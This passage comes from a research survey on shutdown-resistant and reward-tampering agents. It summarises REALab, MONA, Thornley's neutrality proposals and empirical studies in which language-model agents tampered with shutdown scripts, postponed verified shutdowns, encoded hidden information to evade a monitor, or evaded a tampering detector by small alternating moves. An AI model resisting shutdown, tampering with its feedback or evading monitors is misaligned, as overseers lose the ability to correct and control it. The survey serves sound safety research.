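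Having the agent evaluate future outcomes with its current reward function doesn't remove this incentive to tamper, because the current function also rewards fake diamonds. One remedy is to give the function the whole history of the agent's actions and observations, so that it can withhold reward after any step that leads to tampering. In the gridworld, it could give reward only if the agent steps up once, moves right and then stops. But designers who know the right sequence of moves could usually program it directly.

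In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy, basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. To predict what it will see after the fake pictures come off, the agent needs to keep track of where the real diamonds are. A reward function that uses those beliefs can reward the agent for real diamonds and ignore fake ones.

This works only if the function interprets the beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. The agent must also not manipulate its own model of the world. In one model, the numbers (0.9, 0.1) might represent 90% confidence that a diamond is present, and in another, 10% confidence, so an agent could raise its reward by changing how it encodes its beliefs. Designers can prevent this by having the agent plan as if its current model will make all its future predictions, provided the model affects the world only through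 the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues show that suitable belief-based rewards exist for the gridworld, but did not train an agent on them.

Rewards based on history or beliefs do not by themselves protect the reward function. Once the agent replaces that function, the old one no longer determines its reward. Designers therefore need separate remedies for tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs, though one agent can use both.

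A shutdown sensor is more like an input than a reward function, because it reports a fact about the world and tampering makes the report false. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has some reason to keep its observations accurate if it needs them to act, but that this reason disappears when the reward function uses a separate sensor. An agent rarely needs a shutdown sensor's reading to do its work, so it usually lacks this reason to keep the reading accurate.

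A belief-based reward can still leave an agent with an incentive to tamper with a shutdown sensor, because the sensor also determines whether the agent keeps running. Suppose an agent with such a reward blinds the sensor. It knows that someone has pressed the button, but it keeps running, collects more real diamonds, and gets more reward because it correctly believes that it has them. Planning as if no interruption will come removes this incentive. An agent whose reward also depends on the sensor's reading would need both a switch to belief-based reward and this way of planning.

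### Tests in a world where the agent can move its own feedback

*REALab*, by Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020), tests whether trained agents behave as this kind of analysis predicts. Most simulated environments send rewards through a channel that the agent cannot touch. The paper's three-dimensional environment instead stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks along one axis, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading.

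In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple sits behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a switch. It is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. An ordinary agent ignored the apples and carried the blocks to new positions, because this changed its observed reward far more than the apples did.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this environment to test a different kind of feedback. A supervisor rates an action with its later consequences in mind, so the agent only needs to choose the action with the best rating now. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

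For example, suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, and tampering adds 10 to the next rating the agent sees. An agent that always asks about the action it has just taken sees 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If the agent instead draws the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, and tampers half the time, tampering adds 5 on average to both ratings. The agent then sees an average of 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so it learns to work.

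The result depends on tampering affecting every rating equally. If tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering itself, and the agent tampers half the time, tampering averages 5 while working still gets 1, so the agent learns to tamper. If it tampers only one time in twenty, tampering averages 0.5 and the agent learns to work. Uesato and colleagues think the equal-effect assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method can still work if actions that inflate their own ratings are rare enough.

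Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, and an episode counted as tampering if an observed value ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The table gives the results. Q-learning and policy gradients are two standard families of learning algorithm.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
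| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval without decoupling greatly reduced tampering. Agents trained this way gathered apples normally and moved the blocks only when their route brought them close. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients it matched the agent trained on true rewards.

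The detector caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent that had not trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The difference between 78% and 84% means little, because results for ordinary agents varied by about 20 points between training runs.

The supervisor in these experiments was a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, so its ratings were much better than people could usually give. The experiments also concern feedback that the agent learns from, and none of the agents had a shutdown sensor to disable.

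### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Some newer experiments include a sensor whose reading stops the agent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained an agent to push one of two boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so the agent scores higher if it first blocks the camera with a box, which keeps the episode going, and then pushes both boxes into the hole.

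MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains the agent to choose each action only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing how the action turns out. Farquhar and colleagues used a causal diagram to prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control any later state or reward. The agent therefore gains nothing by blocking the camera now in order to score twice later, unless the overseer approves of blocking it.

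*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original released data. After ordinary training, 91.5% of the time the agent blocked the camera and scored twice, and 7.7% of the time it did the intended task. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training stopped it from doing so. Blocking became more common when they let agents plan further ahead, though agents could safely plan further if blocking the camera took more boxes.

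The approval in this test came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Heath replaced that policy with simple learned classifiers. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so this is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

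Farquhar and colleagues found a clearer way for MONA to fail in a test where a language model summarized a loan application, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The applicant's nationality perfectly predicted which decision would earn a reward, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and MONA prevented this. But the model did it again when the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model reached from each summary. An overseer who rates actions by their results could similarly reward an agent for blinding a shutdown sensor, because an agent that keeps running gets more done.

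MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that earns reward within a single step, including misleading the overseer about the current action. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge. The agent will miss good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for systems far more capable than those of early 2025. They advised against using it on the 2025 systems, whose risks they considered low enough to handle through monitoring and correction.

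### What robustness to capability means

Everitt and colleagues say that, for reward tampering, their designs are "robust to arbitrary increases in agent capability." This reasoning is sound for the objective they analyze, because if tampering cannot increase reward, even a better planner cannot use it to gain reward.

This conclusion depends on the diagram being right to omit those arrows. Designers may leave out an arrow because they see no way for a reward function to affect the world except through the agent's actions. A more capable agent might notice that an engineer reads the function every week and that rewriting it would change what the engineer does, a path that existed all along. The designs remain robust as an agent gets better at using known paths, but a more capable agent can also find paths that the diagram wrongly omits.

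Everitt and colleagues also limit their analysis to outer alignment, which concerns whether the training objective is the right one. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained system actually pursues that objective. Suppose trainers use an objective that ignores interruptions, but the agent never has a chance to cover its shutdown sensor during training. A system that learned this objective and one that learned to collect as many diamonds as possible could then behave identically during training, and differ only later, when covering the sensor would let the agent collect more.

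Uesato and colleagues found that the learning algorithm can also change what an agent pursues. Their Q-learning agent corrects for asking about some actions more often than others. Removing this correction raised tampering from 12% to 19% of episodes, although the supervisor's rating rule stayed the same. MONA removes the incentive to tamper that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, but Farquhar and colleagues note that this does not guarantee the agent won't tamper. If developers have also given a model a "character", it may tamper even though its reinforcement learning never encouraged it to.

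An agent with no reason to tamper can still damage a sensor. In the apple experiments, the agent trained on true rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, yet it corrupted the feedback in 6% of episodes. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback working, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. They expect accidents to be more common when the feedback mechanism is near things the agent has to handle. Builders can therefore reduce accidents by placing a shutdown sensor away from the agent's work. Penalizing tampering can also help. Adding the tampering detector to the agent trained on true rewards cut corruption from 6% to 2% of episodes and lowered its average score only from 14.8 to 14.4.

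## Designs that combine a weak motive with a cost

Defenses that rely on cost work poorly when an agent has a great deal to gain by staying on. If designers remove most of that gain, a small cost may be enough. In Carey's shutdown game, the indifferent agent left the button alone when there was a small cost to getting around it. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents not to care how long they run, then relying on the ordinary cost of resisting shutdown to keep them from tampering with the switch.

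### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley calls each possible life of the agent a trajectory and measures its length by the number of time steps before shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, an agent that makes paperclips might prefer a two-step life with five paperclips to a two-step life with four, but it would have no preference between either of these and a three-step life with a million paperclips.

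"Preference" here describes behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when it can have either, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Thornley's Second Theorem assumes that an agent without a preference between two options must be exactly indifferent, so any small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. The new proposal drops that assumption. Thornley compares the agent to someone buying ice cream who always takes mint chocolate chip over plain mint, but picks at random between pistachio and either mint flavor. A large enough change, such as adding raisins to the mint, would make this person prefer the pistachio. The trained agent, by contrast, should never prefer a life of one length to a life of another, however much either is improved.

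Someone could exploit an agent with gaps like these in its preferences by offering a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had free. The agent might fill in the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that it can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, so it doesn't need to change its preferences.

### From no preference to no resistance

An agent that chooses at random between lives of different lengths may still have a preference about whether to resist shutdown. Outside training, a competent agent is never certain how long its life will be. Resisting makes an early shutdown less likely than allowing it does, but every length has some probability either way. The agent is therefore choosing between two gambles over the same set of lengths, and the proposal lets it prefer one to the other.

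The proof first extends the lack of preference from single lives to gambles. Given three further conditions on consistent choice, the agent has no preference between two gambles unless they cover exactly the same lengths. Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference among several things won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. For example, if an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose which flavor to give away, a customer with no preference among the flavors won't bribe the staff to bias the spin.

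Any gamble over the agent's future splits into parts, one for each possible length of that future. The agent has no preference between these parts, so it won't give anything up to shift probability from one to another. Thornley calls this property neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another at every length, and better at one or more, a neutral agent chooses it, regardless of how they affect the chance of each length.

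Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips and can give up one paperclip to make early shutdown unlikely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that shutdown comes after one step | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips if it comes after one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it comes after two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip for any given length of time before shutdown.

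The general result is that a neutral agent never resists shutdown whenever two more premises hold. The first is that the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available option. The second is that resisting is costly, meaning that for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has some way of allowing it that is at least as good at every length and better at one or more.

The cost has to come from the environment, because training for neutrality does not create it, but it can be tiny. Suppose resisting loses the agent a thousandth of a paperclip and the second step yields a million. An ordinary agent expects about 900,000 paperclips from resisting and 100,000 from allowing shutdown. The neutral agent still allows shutdown, because resisting leaves it a thousandth of a paperclip worse off at each length. In the decision rule, the gain from tampering (G) no longer matters, and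 the cost of the attempt (C) only has to be above zero. Thornley expects C to be above zero in almost every situation, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals.

### When resisting is free or brings a benefit

If resisting shutdown costs nothing, a neutral agent has no preference and chooses at random. For example, a very persuasive agent might be able to finish a sentence in two equally useful ways, one of which makes the operator more reluctant to press the shutdown button. Thornley argues that the agent won't reliably choose the wording that delays shutdown. Over many such choices, it may hasten shutdown about as often as it delays it.

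That is reassuring only if the effects can cancel out. Suppose an agent can permanently disable a shutdown sensor at no cost, and does so with probability one half at each opportunity. After ten opportunities, the chance that the sensor still works is 1 in 1,024. Builders therefore need to attach some cost to every action that would permanently disable the sensor, including those that take the agent no effort.

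An agent can also resist shutdown as a by-product of its work. Thornley imagines a neutral agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that site is the most convenient. If there are several independent ways to stop the agent, it is extremely unlikely to block them all by chance. Redundancy works better here than against an agent that gains from resisting, because this agent isn't looking for a weakness that the sensors share.

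Another difficulty arises when staying on after resisting would be evidence of the agent's own power. In the paperclip example, the agent might reason that if it resists and survives to the second step, it must be powerful enough to make ten paperclips instead of two. Resisting is then worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late, so neutrality does not determine whether the agent resists. Thornley notes that surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put very little effort into resisting, and in one example that effort raises its chance of reaching the second step only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

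To settle choices like these, Thornley derives a stronger property. An agent with this property maximizes expected utility but ignores how its actions change the chance of each length, like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. In the simplest version, the agent adds up what an option is worth at each length. Suppose one investment earns $1 at the first step and nothing later, while another earns nothing at the first step and $3 at the second. If shutdown may come after either step, the first investment totals 1 + 1 = 2 and the second investment totals 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

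With this stronger property, a tiny cost is not always enough. In an example adapted from Soares and colleagues, a moneymaking agent will see the result of a coin toss. One result leads to no further income, and the other offers a further $3 but makes early shutdown likely. Before seeing the result, the agent can build a robot that will protect it from shutdown if it gets the $3 offer. The robot doesn't change the odds of the toss, but it makes more of the agent's longer lives profitable, raising their average value from $2.50 to about $3.33, while the shorter life stays at $2. The agent therefore builds the robot if it is free. Thornley shows that a price of $1 deters it. If the two lengths of life count equally, any price above about $0.42 deters it, but one cent does not.

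Agents can gain in this way only if they can commit themselves or another machine before the news arrives. Once the coin has landed, resisting only changes how long the agent runs, so any cost is again enough to deter it. Thornley also expects a neutral agent to build the robot openly if hiding it costs more, which gives operators a chance to notice and stop it.

Designers can raise the cost by training the agent to dislike resisting shutdown, or by promising to stop trading with it if they catch it resisting. Thornley does not rely on this dislike alone, but even a weak and patchy dislike makes the cost condition true in more situations if the agent is neutral.

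### Training agents to vary their length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced a reward function for this kind of training. The agent plays the same small game several times in a row without being able to observe or remember which lengths it chose before. For a coin of value c, it receives a reward of

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current round, k is the number of available lengths, and n is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current length. m is the largest total value the agent could collect in a life of that length, so the agent can earn as much from a perfect short life as from a perfect long one.

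Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in the first two rounds. In the third round, the multiplier is 0.9 if it chooses the short length again and about 1.11 if it chooses the long one. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember its last choice, so its best strategy is to choose at random.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train neural networks in gridworlds. The agent shuts down after a fixed number of steps unless it moves onto a button that delays shutdown. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown, or press the button and have time to reach a coin worth 4. An ideal agent presses the button half the time and, whether or not it presses, always takes the most valuable coin it can reach before shutdown.

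After 100 million training steps, the researchers tested the agents in grids they had not seen before. The agents collected about 74% of the coin value available for the lengths they chose. That share was 11% or 18% higher than ordinary agents achieved, depending on the learning algorithm. The agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on a measure of randomness where an even split between two lengths scores 1. An agent that picked the same length nearly four times out of five would score about the same.

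In a later version of the paper, Cullen and colleagues also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written problems. Each problem had four options, a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. After training, both models almost always avoided the bad options and split their choices nearly evenly between the two good ones.

The researchers then gave the models a kind of choice that was not in the training. The models could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every given length. This trade raised their expected score, but a neutral agent would never make it.

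| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Problems where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The drop supports Thornley's prediction that training on simple choices between lengths leads toward neutrality. But the proof concerns an agent that never accepts a lower score to influence shutdown, and these models still did so in roughly a quarter of cases. The Llama model also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so had no effect on its score or improved it at every length. It may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general, which would be safe here but is not neutrality. Qwen behaved more as the theory predicts, since it favored delaying shutdown when that improved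 its score at every length and was nearly indifferent when the delay had no effect on its score.

The models answered multiple-choice questions and could not affect their own shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan to test larger agents in more complex environments.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that neutrality sacrifices too much performance. A neutral agent reasons like someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they end up in jail, they will be better off having kept the money. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best for each length of time it might run, but ignores that it could do more good by running longer.

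In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and has time to collect both available coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time. If the short game offers coins worth 1 and the long game offers coins worth 100, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral agent averages 50.5. The neutral agent's loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable, but with two equally likely lengths it never exceeds half of what the ordinary agent collects. With ten equally likely lengths and nearly all the value in the longest, the neutral agent would collect about a tenth as much as the ordinary agent.

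Thornley answers the charge of bad reasoning by arguing that tax evaders make a mistake because they would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This doesn't answer the complaint about performance, because the agent's users may care a great deal whether it collects 50 or 100.

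The example exaggerates the loss, because in normal use the agent weighs gambles over many lengths instead of tossing a coin between two lengths. The agent can also protect itself from accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a car crash that disables a robot doesn't count as shutdown. A neutral robot collecting trash will wait for a gap in the traffic if crossing immediately gives it an expected utility of 2 and waiting gives it 3. People do lose the agent's willingness to spend effort on delaying the signal itself, even when they would want it to. For example, it might not ask the operators to postpone a planned stop until a backup finishes.

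A neutral agent can be reckless, which is a more serious loss. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it keeps running, it earns another $100 either way, but stealing raises its chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%. The expected totals are $100 for working and $3 for stealing. The neutral agent steals, because stealing yields a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early.

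Thornley replies that such an agent will still let people shut it down and retrain it to value honesty. Over several rounds, people could correct each kind of reckless behavior as it appears. But they can correct a behavior only after someone notices it, so the method works much better for small thefts than for irreversible harm.

Thorstad regards such losses as a "safety tax" and thinks designers should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before accepting them. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out the benefit of running longer. An agent that maximized total coins would have to prefer running longer, which is the preference they are trying to remove.

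### Finite and infinite penalties for tampering

Designers could instead leave the agent with a preference for running longer and write a penalty for tampering into its utility function. A finite penalty in effect raises the cost of an attempt. In the original decision rule, with L = 50, C = 10 and a 0.6 chance of success, a penalty of 1,000 deters the agent only if its gain from succeeding is below about 1,717.

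*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* calculates how large the number must be in a related case, where the agent receives a bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction. The bonus must exceed the most the agent could gain on its task by disobeying, and it must grow with the number of tasks. If the agent can gain up to 10 per task by disobeying, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task but not for two. Designers who don't know how many tasks the agent will face can't choose a safe finite number in advance.

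An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but the agent would then have no reason to prefer a good way of doing its task to a bad one, because infinity plus 5 is no greater than infinity plus 3. An infinite penalty causes the same problem when outcomes are uncertain, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss.

The paper's strict ranking avoids both problems. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only when they tie. Mathematicians call values ranked this way non-Archimedean. The paper proposes building the top level in by hand, since an agent that learned it from examples could learn the wrong rule. If the examples don't record what the human asked for, and most of them favor shutdown, the agent will learn to cause shutdown even when nobody wants it.

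Strict ranking works well when the agent knows for certain whether an action complies. When the effects are uncertain, even the smallest difference in risk determines which action it chooses. The table compares the three kinds of penalty for a hypothetical agent that can do ordinary work near a sensor, do nothing, or disable the sensor to earn more.

| | Work near the sensor | Do nothing | Disable the sensor |
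|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |
| Value of the work | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Value with a penalty of 1,000 | About 100 | About 0 | 4,000 |
| Value with an infinite penalty | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Rank if avoiding tampering comes first | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With the finite penalty, the agent disables the sensor. With the infinite penalty, it has no basis for choosing. With strict ranking, it does nothing, because working would raise the chance of interfering with the sensor by one in a billion.

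*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* acknowledges this problem for a rule such as "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a robot that followed the rule strictly might refuse to drive out for coffee. The authors consider a shutdown instruction easier to handle because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. This is plausible once an instruction has arrived, but their model takes the instruction as given, so it doesn't cover an agent that blinds the sensor before anyone sends one. Covering that case would require a rule against tampering at the top level, and almost anything the agent does near a sensor or its software carries a small risk of breaking such a rule.

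Designers could tell the agent to ignore risks below one in a million. But an agent with something to gain could then split its tampering into a thousand steps, each just below that threshold, for a total risk of nearly one in a thousand. Limiting the total risk would prevent this, though the agent could still deliberately take as much risk as the limit allows.

A penalty of any size also requires a definition of tampering. Thornley explains why resisting shutdown in general is hard to define. An agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not, and the difference depends on what people want. Training for neutrality requires only the length of each run, which is easy to observe. Thornley therefore expects neutrality to be easier to instill than a reliable aversion to resisting. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested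 that comparison.

### Making shutdown the agent's goal

Designers can also give the agent a reason to shut down, rather than only removing its reason to stay on. Goldstein and Robinson combine a goal of shutting down with an "unfriendly environment", which blocks shutdown until the agent develops a dangerous ability. To guard against hacking, for example, they would lock the shutdown button in a safe that the agent could open only by breaking cryptographic codes. Operators would also offer access to the safe in exchange for useful work. The agent would then have to work for access unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and shut itself down.

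The argument that barriers fail as capability grows also applies to a shutdown-seeking agent, but the failure has a different result. An ordinary agent that defeats its barrier escapes and keeps running, whereas a shutdown-seeking agent reaches its off-switch, which is the outcome the barrier was there to protect.

Goldstein and Robinson see two further advantages. Shutdown is easier to define than most goals, for example as computing use falling below a set level. The agent also can't pursue it too far. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips may keep counting them, or make more in case some are defective, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. An agent that has shut down can't take further precautions.

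Conitzer's safety valve places an off-switch just outside a weak inner barrier, and it needs a quick way through that barrier for every dangerous ability. To catch an agent that gains unrestricted internet access, builders could set up a public website and tell the agent that a single visit will shut it down. To catch one that is learning to manipulate people, they could set puzzles about what other people are thinking and let the agent out if it solves them. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating the people who work with the agent.

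Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which nobody would ever create a dangerous AI:

- For every dangerous combination of abilities, a weaker combination is enough to get through the inner barrier.
- Developers build and fully test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI immediately goes through the barrier and presses the switch.
- The developers then stop building stronger ones.

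The conclusion follows easily, because any dangerous AI would have had a weaker predecessor that shut itself down and ended the project. Conitzer presents the argument to show how much the proposal requires. Developers must anticipate every dangerous ability, and abilities must not jump from harmless to dangerous between one model and the next. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test assumes such a jump. An agent that still had the right goal would shut itself down even after such a jump, but developers would have no earlier test to show whether it had that goal.

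Conitzer worries that the agent could first create other AIs to make sure its shutdown succeeds, or destroy far more than itself. Builders can reduce this risk by making the switch simple and fast, and by specifying that the agent should use it to stop. The switch must also actually stop the agent, or the agent may keep gathering resources to press it again.

Training could also interfere with the goal. A model trained to complete every objective it receives might delay its shutdown until it has finished its secondary task, and make large changes to the world in the meantime. A very capable agent might also develop goals of its own, including self-preservation. Conitzer is less concerned by the objection that the agent will waste time looking for a way out. Builders should be able to design the system so that the agent soon does better by giving up and working. They should also choose puzzles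 that an agent either solves at once or never solves, so that it doesn't shut down years later, when people have come to depend on it.

When an agent wants to be shut down, the main danger is a false shutdown signal rather than a missed one. In the earlier example of three sensors, this reverses the odds, so an agent trying to fake a press has a 0.271 chance of success under the any-one rule and a 0.001 chance under the unanimous rule. The any-one rule best protects people from an agent that wants to stay on, but it is also the easiest for a shutdown-seeking agent to exploit. A false shutdown is safe, but an agent that can trigger one without doing any work is not much use.

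The agent could also persuade or provoke people into stopping it. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an agent that is meant to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures so that its users will turn it off. They suggest a slow shutdown, in which operators leave the agent on but reduce its computing power until it can barely function. Misbehaving would then be a worse way to get shut down than doing the work. This is a reasonable response to disturbing pictures, but if the agent can threaten something worse, operators may have to stop it at once, which achieves its goal.

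## How language-model agents respond to barriers and to instructions

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and edit files. Its goals come partly from training and partly from the instructions for each task. Developers don't write its utility function, so they can't edit one to remove its gain from tampering. They can make tampering harder by restricting what the agent can reach, or they can change its instructions. A new instruction can reduce the gain from tampering, but only if training has made the agent give weight to instructions of that kind.

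### Math problems interrupted by a shutdown

In a 2026 study that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems. Each model fetched its next problem by running a command. Partway through, the researchers warned the model that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The script was in the model's working environment, so the model could tamper with it. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

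The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% of the time when told that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction. In the decision rule, these instructions reduced G, the gain from tampering, without making the script harder to reach.

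Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced the rate of resistance to zero in three leading models. According to Thorstad, the team did this by also explaining how to comply, which was to keep running the command that fetched the next problem. Resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that it would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more, so the result is evidence against survival as the motive. The models more likely resisted because they had been told to finish the problems and nobody had made clear whether finishing or allowing shutdown took priority.

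That explanation is only partly reassuring, because an agent can resist shutdown without a survival drive, as Russell's remark about fetching coffee shows. The clearer instruction worked by changing what the models were trying to achieve. They may still have noticed the advantage of staying on, and they may act on it in situations the instruction doesn't cover. For example, an agent told to allow shutdown might still delete a slow monitoring program that also carries the shutdown signal.

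Developers could try a broader instruction, such as "never do anything the operators would object to if they understood it." This would cover many more cases, but the agent would have to judge correctly what the operators would object to and prioritize that judgment over its task.

Thorstad gives further reasons for caution about the original results. The models' task could not cause serious harm, the study used only one kind of task, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the study. The results without the instruction matter more for someone designing a shutdown sensor, because they show what three capable models did when they had not been told to leave the shutdown script alone.

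### Shutdown requests that an agent can verify

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested shutdown requests during a much wider range of work. The team, which includes Thornley, took recordings of agents doing software tasks, cut each one off at some point, inserted a shutdown request, and asked a model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask the controlling software to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. The researchers counted postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task as non-compliance.

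They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six differently worded requests at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. Non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks; 1.4% on SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents; and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

In earlier runs on the first two collections, the requests arrived as plain text, without a named operator for the models to trust or a signature to check. The table compares the non-compliance rates.

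| Model | SWE-bench, signed | SWE-bench, unsigned | Terminal-Bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

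A signature is a hardening measure, but here it also seems to have made agents more willing to stop. A language model receives instructions and working data as one stream of text, so an outsider could have planted an unsigned order to stop. A model that ignores such an order may be doing what its operator would want. Even with signatures available, 38.6% of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench described the request as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check.

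The comparison does not isolate the effect of the signature, because the later runs also named a trusted operator and reminded the model in each request that it could verify the message. The unsigned runs were also smaller, with 300 responses from each model on each collection instead of 3,000, but most of the differences are too large for chance to explain.

Biyani and colleagues also hid fake halt orders in files and query results that the agents read. Here the correct response was to keep going. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok in 15 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12, while Fable stopped once and Qwen never did. If an agent can't check who sent a request, training it to stop more readily may also make it easier for outsiders to stop.

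Some agents confirmed that a request was authentic and kept working anyway. These cases made up 60.8% of the non-compliance on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench, or less than 1% of all tests in each collection. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. Confusion over the available responses may explain some of the SWE-chat figure, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant cases the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

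The wording of the request had a large effect on compliance. On Terminal-Bench, models failed to comply with 31.1% of unsigned requests that told them to stop because they had used 95% of their token budget, the amount of text they were allowed to process. They failed to comply with only 3.1% of those that cited an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer. Kimi treated one budget warning as a reason to hurry and wrote that it needed to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

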